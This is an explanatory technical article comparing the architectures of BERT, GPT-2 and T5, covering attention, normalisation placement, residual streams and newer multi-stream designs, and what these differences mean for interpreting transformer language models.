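# Architectural differences among BERT, GPT and T5 and why they matter for interpreting transformer language models

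## BERT, GPT and T5 compared part by part

BERT, GPT and T5 are language models based on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation. The original transformer had an encoder, which turned the source sentence into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder, which used those vectors to write the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Google's BERT, from 2018, has only an encoder, OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder, and Google's T5, from 2019, has both. The three names have since become shorthand for the encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder families of models.

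Interpretability researchers try to work out why a transformer language model produced a given output, or what its internal vectors represent. Their methods rest on assumptions about the network, for example that the contributions of its parts add up, or that information flows only from left to right. Some of these assumptions hold or fail depending on whether the model is an encoder, a decoder or an encoder-decoder. Others depend on smaller design decisions that differ between BERT and GPT-2 but have nothing to do with this distinction. The effects of the two are easy to confuse, because a researcher who moves a method from GPT-2 to BERT changes both the type of architecture and these smaller decisions at once.

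### One token through one layer

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how T5 trains with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." We can follow one token from that sentence, "party", through a model the size of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models.

The model first looks up the token's embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers, in a table with one entry for every item in its vocabulary. Attention by itself ignores order, so every transformer also needs some signal of the token's position. T5 supplies this signal inside the attention computation, while BERT and GPT-2 add to the embedding a second learned vector that depends only on position. The sum starts the residual stream at that position, a running vector to which every later step adds its output.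 Twelve transformer layers follow, each with two sublayers, an attention block and a feed-forward block.

Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. From the vector $x_i$ at each position $i$, the block computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q,\qquad k_i = x_i W_K,\qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

It then takes the dot product of the query at "party" with the key at every position, including "party" itself. A high dot product means a close match. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output at "party" is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence as the rows of three matrices, the formula is

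$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector and $M$ is the mask. The mask is zero for every pair of positions that may interact and a very large negative number for every other pair, so that the softmax gives those pairs a weight of practically nothing. BERT-base runs twelve of these computations side by side in each layer. Each one is an attention head, with its own matrices and with $d_k = 64$. The block joins the twelve outputs end to end, which makes 768 numbers again, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, $W_O$.

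The three models differ on whether to divide attention scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 dimensions a typical score has a magnitude of around 8. Suppose two tokens score 16 and 8. The softmax gives the first one 99.97% of the weight. After division by 8, the scores are 2 and 1, and the split is 73 to 27. The transformer's inventors only suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region of tiny gradients, where learning stalls. *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer* (2023) quotes their reasoning and tests it with 32 random keys and 500 random queries. Even at 16 dimensions, the unscaled softmax badly distorted the distribution of the original scores. The paper also notes that scores can grow for reasons other than dimension,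 which a fixed divisor does not correct.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\phi(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function $\phi$ to each number, and projects the result back to 768. In the original T5, $\phi$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

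Neither block overwrites the vector at "party". The layer adds the block's output to the residual stream, so that what the embedding and the earlier layers wrote there can survive alongside the new material. Left alone, a long series of additions would let the numbers drift in scale, and so every model also normalises. Two operations are in common use:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta,\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

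Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d = 768$ numbers in one token's vector, $\gamma$ is a learned gain, $\beta$ is a learned bias and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Real code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. RMSNorm omits the bias and does not subtract the mean. A post-norm model normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, while a pre-norm model normalises only the copy that a sublayer is about to use.

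*Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, the BERT implementation in Hugging Face's widely used open-source library, shows the post-norm order. The attention routine computes scores, divides them by the square root of the head size, adds the mask, applies the softmax and averages the values. A separate output routine then multiplies by $W_O$, adds the block's original input and applies LayerNorm to the sum. The feed-forward block also ends by adding its input and applying LayerNorm. The vector for "party" therefore passes through 24 normalisations in twelve layers, and the residual connections do not bypass any of them.

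After the last layer, an output head turns the final vector into a prediction. Its main part is the unembedding, a matrix that maps the vector to one score, or logit, per vocabulary item. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

### The three models side by side

Interpretability researchers usually study the smallest or second-smallest version of each model, and these three versions are similar in shape. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose the size of BERT-base to match the first GPT. Raffel's team then designed each half of the T5 baseline to resemble BERT-base.

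| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | T5-base (original release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Encoder-only | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 12 in the encoder, 12 in the decoder |
| Width and heads | 768; 12 heads of 64 | 768; 12 heads of 64 | 768; 12 heads of 64 |
| Feed-forward block | 3,072 units, GELU | 3,072 units, GELU | 3,072 units, ReLU |
| Parameters | 110 million | 124 million | about 220 million |
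| Vocabulary | about 30,000 | 50,257 | about 32,000 |
| Mask | None, apart from padding | Causal | None in the encoder; causal in the decoder; cross-attention covers the whole input |
| Training objective | Masked words and next-sentence prediction | Next token | Missing spans of text |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Its place | Post-norm | Pre-norm, plus one after the last layer | Pre-norm, plus one at the end of each half |
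| Word order | Learned vector per position, up to 512 | Learned vector per position, up to 1,024 | Relative position bias on attention scores |
| Attention scores | Divided by 8 | Divided by 8 | Not divided |
| Biases in linear maps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output head | Dense layer, GELU, LayerNorm, unembedding, bias | Unembedding | Fixed rescaling, unembedding |

In all three models the unembedding reuses the input embedding matrix.

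The models differ less than their parameter counts suggest. Each layer of BERT-base or GPT-2 small has about 7.1 million weights, with 4 × 768² in attention and 2 × 768 × 3,072 in the feed-forward block. Twelve layers make 85 million in both models, and GPT-2's larger vocabulary accounts for most of the gap between their totals of 110 and 124 million. T5-base is about twice the size because it has both an encoder and a decoder stack, and each decoder layer has a third sublayer, cross-attention. Cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's output.

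BERT has two additional steps that are easy to miss. First, its input is the sum of three embeddings, for the token, its position and its segment (the first or second of two texts in the same input), and Hugging Face's code applies LayerNorm to that sum before the first layer. The word and position information has therefore already been rescaled together when it reaches that layer. Second, BERT's output head applies a 768-by-768 dense layer, a GELU nonlinearity and another LayerNorm between the last layer and the unembedding, where GPT-2 has only its final LayerNorm. Multiplying a BERT vector directly by the unembedding skips these output steps.

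T5 normalises a copy of each sublayer's input, runs the sublayer on that copy, and adds the result to the original, unnormalised vector. This is clear from the T5 code, written in Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, but the paper is ambiguous. Raffel and colleagues write that normalisation applies to the input of each sublayer and that a skip connection then adds the sublayer's input to its output, which could mean the normalised input. According to a comment in the code, the normalisation has no bias and does not subtract the mean, which makes it RMSNorm, though the paper calls it a simplified layer normalisation.

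A second comment in that file concerns the attention scores. T5 leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and starts the query weights at a scale smaller by the same factor. *Amos* (2022), a paper about an optimiser, describes the same arrangement. The change doesn't limit what the model can express because, as *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) notes, a constant factor on the scores can move into the query or key matrix. The two versions also train alike under Adafactor, T5's optimiser, which sizes its steps in proportion to the weights. A researcher who recomputes T5's attention with a routine written for BERT will wrongly divide the scores by 8 and get attention maps that are much too flat.

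The name "T5" is also ambiguous. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) describes a T5 whose feed-forward block has three weight matrices instead of two. The first projection passes through GELU, the second multiplies the result entry by entry, and the third maps the product back. *Amos* describes a T5 whose output matrix is separate from the input embeddings. Both features belong to a later release, version 1.1. The parameter counts are consistent with this. The 2024 paper gives 247 million and Raffel and colleagues give 220 million, and a separate output matrix of 32,000 by 768 would add about 25 million. The version matters for interpretation because the original T5 uses the same vector to represent a word at the input and to score it at the output, while version 1.1 uses separate vectors.

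### What each model learned to predict

BERT cannot be trained to predict the next word in the usual way, because every position has access to every other, including the one that holds the answer. Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the tokens in each training sequence for prediction. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token, replaced another 10% with a random token and left the last 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the mask token does not appear when people later use the model, so a network trained to predict only at mask tokens would face unfamiliar input. Unlike GPT-2, BERT was therefore trained on text with gaps, which matters when a method explains a prediction by deleting words.

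BERT's second training task was to predict whether one passage really followed another. Half of the training examples paired a passage with the one that followed it, and half paired it with a random one. The model made its prediction from the final vector of a special token at the start of the input, and the finished model was right 97 to 98% of the time. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, but many later users have taken it as a summary of the whole text.

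GPT-1 and GPT-2 predict each token from the ones before it. The causal mask hides the later tokens, so in a single pass over a sentence the models learn from a prediction at every position, whereas BERT learns from predictions at about one position in seven.

T5's objective combines elements of both. In the example sentence, the encoder receives the text with one placeholder in the position of "for inviting" and a second in the position of "last". The decoder has to produce, from left to right, the first placeholder, "for inviting", the second placeholder, "last" and a closing placeholder. The baseline drops 15% of tokens at random and merges neighbouring gaps. The checkpoints that Google released were trained with longer gaps, three tokens on average, and on a mixture that included labelled tasks such as translation and question answering. A finding about the released T5-base is therefore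 about a model already trained on those tasks. The version 1.1 checkpoints were not trained on them before fine-tuning.

These objectives also determine which output there is to explain. A classifier made from BERT has a new output layer with one score per class, and the target of an explanation is one of those scores. For GPT-2, the natural target is the logit of the next token. T5 takes text as input and generates text as output for every task. To classify whether one sentence follows from another, it generates a label such as "entailment", and to summarize, it generates many words, each conditional on the ones before it. An importance score for T5's output therefore has to specify which output token it refers to.

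The training data differ too. BERT was trained on books and English Wikipedia, GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and T5 on about 750 gigabytes of filtered web text. Raffel and colleagues report that BERT was trained on roughly 137 billion tokens and their own baseline on 34 billion. The released T5 models were trained on about a trillion. If an explanation method gives different results for BERT and T5, architecture is only one possible cause.

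### What the family fixes and what it leaves open

Whether a model is an encoder, a decoder or both determines which positions can exchange information and whether the model has cross-attention. It also largely determines the training objective, because a model that sees its whole input cannot learn by predicting tokens it already has. Raffel and colleagues call the attention mask a major distinguishing factor between architectures, but they also describe a single stack that somewhat blurs the distinction. Its mask leaves the input fully visible and is causal only for the output, and the model behaves much like BERT on classification tasks.

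Everything else in the table can vary without changing a model's family. The best evidence comes from two 2018 models, BERT-base and GPT-1, which Devlin and colleagues describe as nearly identical in architecture apart from the attention masking. BERT-base kept GPT-1's twelve layers, width of 768, twelve heads, learned position vectors, GELU and post-norm. A year later, OpenAI moved the normalisation in GPT-2, which still belongs to the same family as GPT-1. In Hugging Face's BERT code, one setting turns BERT's layer into a decoder layer and another gives it cross-attention, and neither moves the normalisation.

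| Model | Family | Normalisation | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | Encoder-decoder | LayerNorm, post-norm | Fixed sine waves added to embeddings |
| GPT-1 (2018) | Decoder-only | LayerNorm, post-norm | Learned position vectors |
| BERT (2018) | Encoder-only | LayerNorm, post-norm | Learned position vectors |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Decoder-only | LayerNorm, pre-norm | Learned position vectors |
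| T5 (2019) | Encoder-decoder | RMSNorm, pre-norm | Relative position bias |
| BART (2019) | Encoder-decoder | LayerNorm, post-norm | Learned position vectors |
| ModernBERT (2024) | Encoder-only | LayerNorm without bias, pre-norm | RoPE |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Decoder-only | RMSNorm, pre-norm | RoPE |

Each family appears in the table with both placements. BART, from Facebook's research group, is an encoder-decoder like T5, but its layers are built like BERT's, including the normalisation of the embeddings. Its base version has six layers in each half and a width of 768, and its large version has twelve and 1,024. It is trained to restore damaged text, and its decoder outputs the entire original, whereas T5's outputs only the missing pieces. ModernBERT is an encoder trained to predict masked words, without the next-sentence task. Its base version has 22 layers and 149 million parameters, and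 it accepts 8,192 tokens. It encodes position with RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. Two out of every three layers restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens. A result attributed to BERT being an encoder should also hold for ModernBERT. If it doesn't, normalisation or position encoding is a more likely cause than the family.

Most studies compare BERT with GPT-2, but the two differ in mask, objective and placement of normalisation, which makes the effects of these differences hard to separate. GPT-1 would be a cleaner comparison for BERT, although the data and the objective would still differ, and BART would be a cleaner comparison for T5 for studying the effect of normalisation. Raffel and colleagues did not isolate the effect of their own changes to the layer either. They regarded these changes as independent of the questions they were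 studying and left testing their effect to future work.

GPT-2 is no longer typical of decoders. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compares it with several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3 replaces LayerNorm with RMSNorm, learned position vectors with RoPE, and the plain GELU block with SwiGLU, a gated block that multiplies two projections together, as in the later T5. It also uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Heads in Llama 3 are therefore less separate than in GPT-2, and altering one value vector alters the input to a whole group. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B keeps most of this design and also normalises the queries and keys. Google's Gemma 3 27B applies RMSNorm at more points around each sublayer, and only one layer in six attends across the full sequence, while the other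 five attend only to nearby tokens. Some Qwen3 models also replace the single feed-forward block with many alternatives, and each token uses only a few of them.

Raschka warns that naming a model family is not enough for an exact comparison, because every family changes between generations. The name "GPT" is even less precise, because OpenAI has not published complete layer-level specifications for its recent proprietary models. Interpretability findings about "GPT" are nearly always about GPT-2 or another open decoder.

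Surveys still often sort explanation methods by model family. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does so throughout, placing word-importance scores, classifiers on internal vectors and attention displays under encoders; prompting and mechanistic analysis under decoders; and methods based on cross-attention under encoder-decoders. This is a useful record of which methods people have tried on which models, but a weaker guide to which methods will work. The survey's overview lists word-importance methods in all three families. It also lists T5 and BART together, as subjects of the same studies, although T5 normalises a copy of the residual stream and BART normalises the stream itself.

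### Five kinds of explanation

Attribution scores each input word by how much it raised or lowered a particular output. An attention map displays a head's softmax weights, showing how much a word such as "party" drew on each position. Probing freezes the model and trains a small classifier on its internal vectors to test whether a property such as part of speech can be predicted from them. Other methods pass the residual stream at an intermediate layer through the model's own output head to get the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Interventions change an activation mid-run, often by copying in its value from a different sentence, and measure the effect on the output.

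## Where normalisation sits on the residual path

Probes and intermediate predictions both take their data from the residual stream, and many interventions change it. What the stream contains depends on where the model normalises. If $F$ is a sublayer and Norm is either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the two updates are

$$\text{post-norm: }\; x' = \mathrm{Norm}\big(x+F(x)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: }\; x' = x+F\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x)\big)$$

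The difference between BERT's post-norm and the pre-norm of GPT-2 and T5 looks minor over a single sublayer but becomes large over the 24 sublayers of BERT-base, because the effects of successive normalisations multiply.

### Unrolling the two updates

Let $x_0$ be the embedding of one token and $a_i$ the vector that sublayer $i$ adds. In a pre-norm model, the stream after three sublayers and after $n$ sublayers is

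$$x_3 = x_0+a_1+a_2+a_3,\qquad x_n = x_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i$$

In GPT-2 and T5, every term in the residual sum has a coefficient of 1, however early it was added. The final normalisation rescales all the terms in the same way, so their proportions don't change.

For post-norm, it helps to ignore the learned gain, the bias and the mean subtraction at first, so that each normalisation only divides by a number $\sigma_i$. Then $x_1=(x_0+a_1)/\sigma_1$, and after three sublayers

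$$x_3=\frac{x_0+a_1}{\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_3}+\frac{a_2}{\sigma_2\sigma_3}+\frac{a_3}{\sigma_3}$$

Each normalisation divides everything already in the stream, so the earliest terms are divided the most times. Each divisor $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of a single vector, so it differs between "party" and "week" in the same sentence.

Including the omitted parts makes the formula longer but doesn't change its form. The gain multiplies each of the 768 entries by its own factor, and the mean subtraction removes one direction from every term. The bias adds a new term at every step, which later normalisations rescale. The full formula for BERT-base's final vector therefore contains the embedding, 24 sublayer outputs and 24 bias vectors, all with different multipliers.

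### An example with 24 sublayers

Suppose the embedding's entries have variance one, and each of 24 sublayers adds an independent vector whose entries also have variance one. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an untrained post-norm network in nearly these terms. The variances of independent vectors add, so each normalisation divides by $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,x+\mathrm{Var}\,a}$, where $x$ is the sublayer's input and $a$ is its output. Here that is always $\sqrt2$.

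After 24 divisions by $\sqrt2$, the embedding's coefficient in the post-norm stream is $2^{-12}$, or about 0.0002. The last sublayer's output has a coefficient of 0.71 and the one before it 0.5. The last sublayer supplies half of the final vector's variance, and the last six sublayers (three layers) supply 98%.

In the pre-norm stream the embedding's coefficient is still 1. The final vector has variance 25 and so a standard deviation of 5, which makes the embedding a fifth as long as the whole vector. Each of the 25 terms contributes 4% of the variance. Even after the final normalisation divides everything by 5, the embedding's coefficient is about 800 times as large as in the post-norm model.

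Trained models depart from this picture, and untrained ones do too, to a lesser extent. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses an untrained network in which a feed-forward block adds a variance of only one half, because ReLU discards half of its input on average, and an attention block adds between zero and one. With those sizes, the embedding's coefficient after twelve post-norm layers would be between 0.0014 and 0.09, several times to several hundred times the figure in the simple example. The coefficient is very sensitive to the size of the updates, which training changes. Training also makes the updates depend on one another, so a later sublayer can reinforce or cancel an earlier one.

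Liu and colleagues tracked these proportions while training translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers. In the post-norm model, each layer's output depended heavily on its newest update throughout training. In the pre-norm model, the output first depended evenly on all earlier sublayers, then shifted towards the newest, though never as far as in post-norm. How much of a token's earlier representation survives in a trained BERT has to be measured, a question that comes up again in connection with attention weights.

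### Why the field moved to pre-norm

Developers changed the layout to make training easier, not to help interpretability. Post-norm transformers needed a warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises slowly from almost zero. Xiong and colleagues showed how sensitive these models were to the length of the warm-up and the learning rate. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimiser scored about 34 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after the usual 4,000 warm-up steps. Without warm-up it scored 8.45. With 500 steps it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate.

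Their explanation concerns gradients, the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights. A gradient that passes backwards through LayerNorm is multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{d}/\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of the vector that entered the normalisation. In a post-norm network, this length is the same at any depth. In a pre-norm network the squared length grows in proportion to the number of layers $L$, and so the final normalisation shrinks the gradients by a factor of about $\sqrt L$. For the last feed-forward matrix, the upper bounds are

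$$\text{post-norm: } O\big(d\sqrt{\ln d}\big)\qquad\qquad\text{pre-norm: } O\Big(d\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln d}{L}}\Big)$$

The proof covers a simplified network with one attention head, uniform attention weights and random inputs. Measurements on ordinary untrained transformers showed the same pattern. As the encoder and decoder grew from 6 to 14 layers each, the post-norm gradient stayed near 1.6 while the pre-norm gradient fell. The pre-norm models then trained well without warm-up, and on the German task they performed about as well after nine epochs as the post-norm models did after fifteen.

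Xiong's group also trained a pre-norm version of BERT-base without warm-up, starting at a learning rate of 0.0003. The post-norm version diverged at that rate.

Liu and colleagues doubted that gradients were the root cause. Combining a post-norm encoder with a pre-norm decoder fixed the vanishing gradients they had found in post-norm decoders, but the 18-layer model still diverged. They proposed that post-norm networks amplify small changes to their weights. At initialisation, the resulting shift in the output is proportional to a sum over all sublayers. Each sublayer adds the share of the variance at that point that comes from its own update. In the 24-sublayer example, this share is 1/2 at every sublayer of the post-norm model, for a total of 12. In the pre-norm model it is 1/2 at the first sublayer, 1/3 at the second and 1/25 at the last, for a total of about 2.8. The prediction fitted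 random changes to the weights almost perfectly ($R^2=0.99$) and real optimiser steps less well ($R^2=0.75$).

Pre-norm trains more stably than post-norm but can produce a worse model. In a search over 15 training settings, Liu's pre-norm model converged every time, while the post-norm model diverged in seven. In seven of the eight settings where both converged, post-norm gave the better model. Late pre-norm sublayers add to a residual stream whose magnitude is already large, so each one changes it only slightly, and a stack of such layers behaves more like a wide network than a deep one.

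*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, Moonshot AI, 2026) describes the same problem in current large models. In its 27-layer pre-norm baseline, outputs grew towards the end of the network, because late sublayers need large outputs to have much influence on the sum. Ranking the components of a pre-norm model by the length of the vectors they add will therefore tend to place late ones high just because they are late.

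### Normalising a sublayer's output

Several newer models normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, a layout that differs from both BERT's and GPT-2's, as Raschka describes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the sublayer's output instead of its input, and Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both.

| Layout | Update | Plain sum? | Examples |
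|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\mathrm{Norm}(x+F(x))$ | No | Original transformer, GPT-1, BERT, BART |
| DeepNorm | $\mathrm{Norm}(\alpha x+F(x))$ | No | Leela Chess Zero |
| Pre-norm | $x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ | Yes | GPT-2, T5, Llama 3 |
| Output only | $x+\mathrm{Norm}(F(x))$ | Yes | OLMo 2 |
| Both sides | $x+\mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$ | Yes | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

Raschka calls the OLMo 2 layout a form of post-norm because the normalisation comes after the sublayer. For interpretation, it belongs with GPT-2 because nothing rescales the residual stream. The developers adopted it for stable training, but the published comparison tests it together with normalised queries and keys, so it is hard to tell how much the placement contributed.

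In GPT-2, an attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs plus a bias, so each head adds its own output directly to the residual stream. In OLMo 2 and Gemma, the normalisation divides the combined output of all the heads by a common number, so how much one head adds to the stream depends on what the other heads in the block produced.

Post-norm is still in use. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is a 15-layer encoder with one token for each square of the board. The network uses DeepNorm, a version of post-norm that multiplies the old stream by a constant $\alpha$ before adding the update. The constant slows the decay, so with $\alpha=2$ the embedding's coefficient in the 24-sublayer example would be 0.07 instead of 0.0002.

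### The residual stream as a shared channel

Many interpretability researchers think of the residual stream as a channel that all the sublayers share. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, credits this view to Elhage and colleagues (2021). Each sublayer reads from the stream, computes something and writes the result back by addition.

The reading step is what makes this view useful. To form its queries, an attention head multiplies the normalised stream by a matrix, and matrix multiplication distributes over a sum. If $s$ is the normalisation's divisor, and the matrix absorbs its gain and mean subtraction, then apart from a constant the query in a pre-norm model is

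$$q=\frac{1}{s}\Big(x_0W_Q+a_1W_Q+\dots+a_nW_Q\Big)$$

with one part for every earlier sublayer. A head in layer 2 can thus influence a head in layer 9 directly, even if no layer between them takes part. A researcher can multiply the first head's output matrix by the second head's query matrix and see, without running the model, which signals could pass between them. In BERT, 14 normalisations lie between the same two heads. Their gains are fixed and can go into the product, but their divisors depend on the token, so the weights alone do not give the strength of the connection.

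The residual stream concept therefore fits pre-norm models best. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) introduces the stream specifically as a feature of the pre-norm transformer, and Sandmann and colleagues point out that post-norm transforms the stream at every layer. BERT also has a running vector at each position that one can probe or replace, but it isn't a simple record of what each sublayer added.

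Even in GPT-2, that record has limits. A coefficient of 1 means that no multiplication has changed a term, but a later sublayer can add the opposite vector, which cancels the term's information even though both terms remain in the sum. Later terms can also depend on earlier ones. Sublayer 9 computes its output from a stream that contains $a_2$, so removing $a_2$ also changes $a_9$. A tally of direct contributions counts this indirect effect of sublayer 2 under sublayer 9.

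The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than its components can write to in total. In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 attention heads can write to 64 dimensions, which makes 9,216 in a stream of 768, before counting the 36,864 feed-forward units. Different components must therefore use overlapping directions, and a probe that finds a property in the stream does not identify which of them put it there. Finally, normalisation divides each component's input by a number that depends on the whole sum, so one large term reduces the effect of all the others. This is a source of error in methods that attribute effects to single components.

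### Several streams in place of one

A later sublayer receives only the total of what earlier ones produced. Some recent models relax this by keeping several residual streams for each token. In hyper-connections, the state is a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, usually four, and each row is a stream of the ordinary width. The update is

$$X_{l+1}=H^{\mathrm{res}}_l X_l+\big(H^{\mathrm{post}}_l\big)^{\top}F_l\big(H^{\mathrm{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

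$H^{\mathrm{pre}}$ combines the four streams into one vector for the sublayer, $H^{\mathrm{post}}$ distributes the sublayer's output over the streams, and $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three from the current token. When $n=1$ and all three equal 1, the formula reduces to the pre-norm update, where $F$ includes the input normalisation.

Unrolling this rule gives a sum in which each term is multiplied by the product of all later mixing matrices, much as each term in BERT is divided by later divisors. Without constraints, these products can become huge. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the products amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. The team, at DeepSeek, therefore developed manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which require $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ to have no negative entries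 and to have rows and columns that each sum to one. The model approximates such a matrix by rescaling rows and columns in turn, 20 times. Products of such matrices also meet these requirements, and the largest amplification fell to about 1.6 times.

The constraint makes each column of the mixing matrix sum to one, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. The sum of the four streams therefore still equals the sum of the starting streams plus every sublayer's output times a learned weight, apart from approximation errors that build up with depth. However, each sublayer's input is its own weighted combination of the streams, which need not equal this total.

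The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC ended training with a loss 0.021 below the ordinary version's, and it scored 51.0 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 43.8 for the ordinary version. According to Raschka, DeepSeek has since used mHC with four streams in its V4-Pro and V4-Flash models.

To find out what the separate streams do, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained and released an mHC model with 781 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large. They first ran it normally, stored all the streams and froze the mixing matrices. Next they set two of the four streams to zero at one layer and measured the damage as KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted token probabilities had moved. Then they restored one of the two streams from the stored copy. Recovery is the fraction of the damage that this undid:

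$$\text{Recovery}(+i,-j)=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{only } j \text{ removed})}{\mathrm{KL}(i\text{ and }j\text{ removed})}$$

The averages over all layers were:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
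| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

The recoveries for each pair add up to between 138% and 155%, rather than the 100% expected if the two removals did independent damage. This suggests that the streams hold overlapping content, although KL divergence does not grow linearly, so the sums cannot show exactly how much. Stream 1 is the less useful stream in every pair that includes it. Peng and colleagues highlight streams 1 and 3, whose recoveries differ by 15.9 percentage points even though their vectors are geometrically similar. They found no pair of streams that could restore the model's behaviour only when both were present.

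One weakness of the design is that the model never receives a stream of zeros in normal use. Freezing the mixing matrices makes the comparison cleaner, but it also prevents the model from rerouting around the damage as it otherwise might. The model is also weak. It passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so for activation patching too, the team measured shifts in its whole output distribution instead of counting correct answers.

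Other mHC models use their streams differently. In small models with four streams, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that one stream supplied most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output. The streams mixed little after the first layers. On text like the training data, switching off the mixing in five layers out of six changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. On another corpus, the large model's perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15. By contrast, *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that a typical sublayer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses about two streams, and that the dominant one changes with depth.

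In both studies, most mixing happens early. This makes interpretation easier because stream 2 in one late layer is largely the same stream in the next, so a researcher can follow it. Whether a single stream holds most of the information seems to depend on the model.

### Attention over earlier sublayers

Attention residuals go further and do away with the running sum. The Kimi Team's design keeps the output of every earlier sublayer and computes a new weighted average for each sublayer that follows. With $v_0$ for the embedding and $v_i$ for the output of sublayer $i$, the input to sublayer $l$ is

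$$h_l=\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{i\to l}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to l}=\frac{\exp\big(w_l\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l\cdot\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

Here $w_l$ is a single learned vector for each sublayer. This is ordinary attention applied across the network's depth instead of the sequence, and the RMSNorm prevents a source from getting a high weight just because its norm is large. Training starts with $w_l=0$, which gives every source the same weight. Because the sublayer normalises its input, the network begins as a standard pre-norm transformer.

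Storing every output takes a lot of memory in a large model, so a block version adds up outputs as usual within each group of sublayers and applies the weighting only between groups. In a comparison of 16-layer models, the loss was 1.766 for pre-norm, 1.737 for the full version and 1.746 for the block version. Replacing the attention weights with fixed learned numbers gave a loss of 1.749, so more than half of the full version's gain did not require weights that vary with the input. Raschka, in *attention residuals*, calls the improvements consistent but modest, with an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in use. Kimi (2026) lists the technique as one of two architectural foundations of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that uses the block version.

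The trained weights retain some of the old structure. Most sublayers gave the greatest weight to the sublayer just before them, and the embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the input to attention blocks. Inspecting the weights also gives the exact coefficient of each source in a sublayer's input. But the coefficients differ between sublayers and between tokens, so a single vector no longer represents the state of the computation at a given depth.

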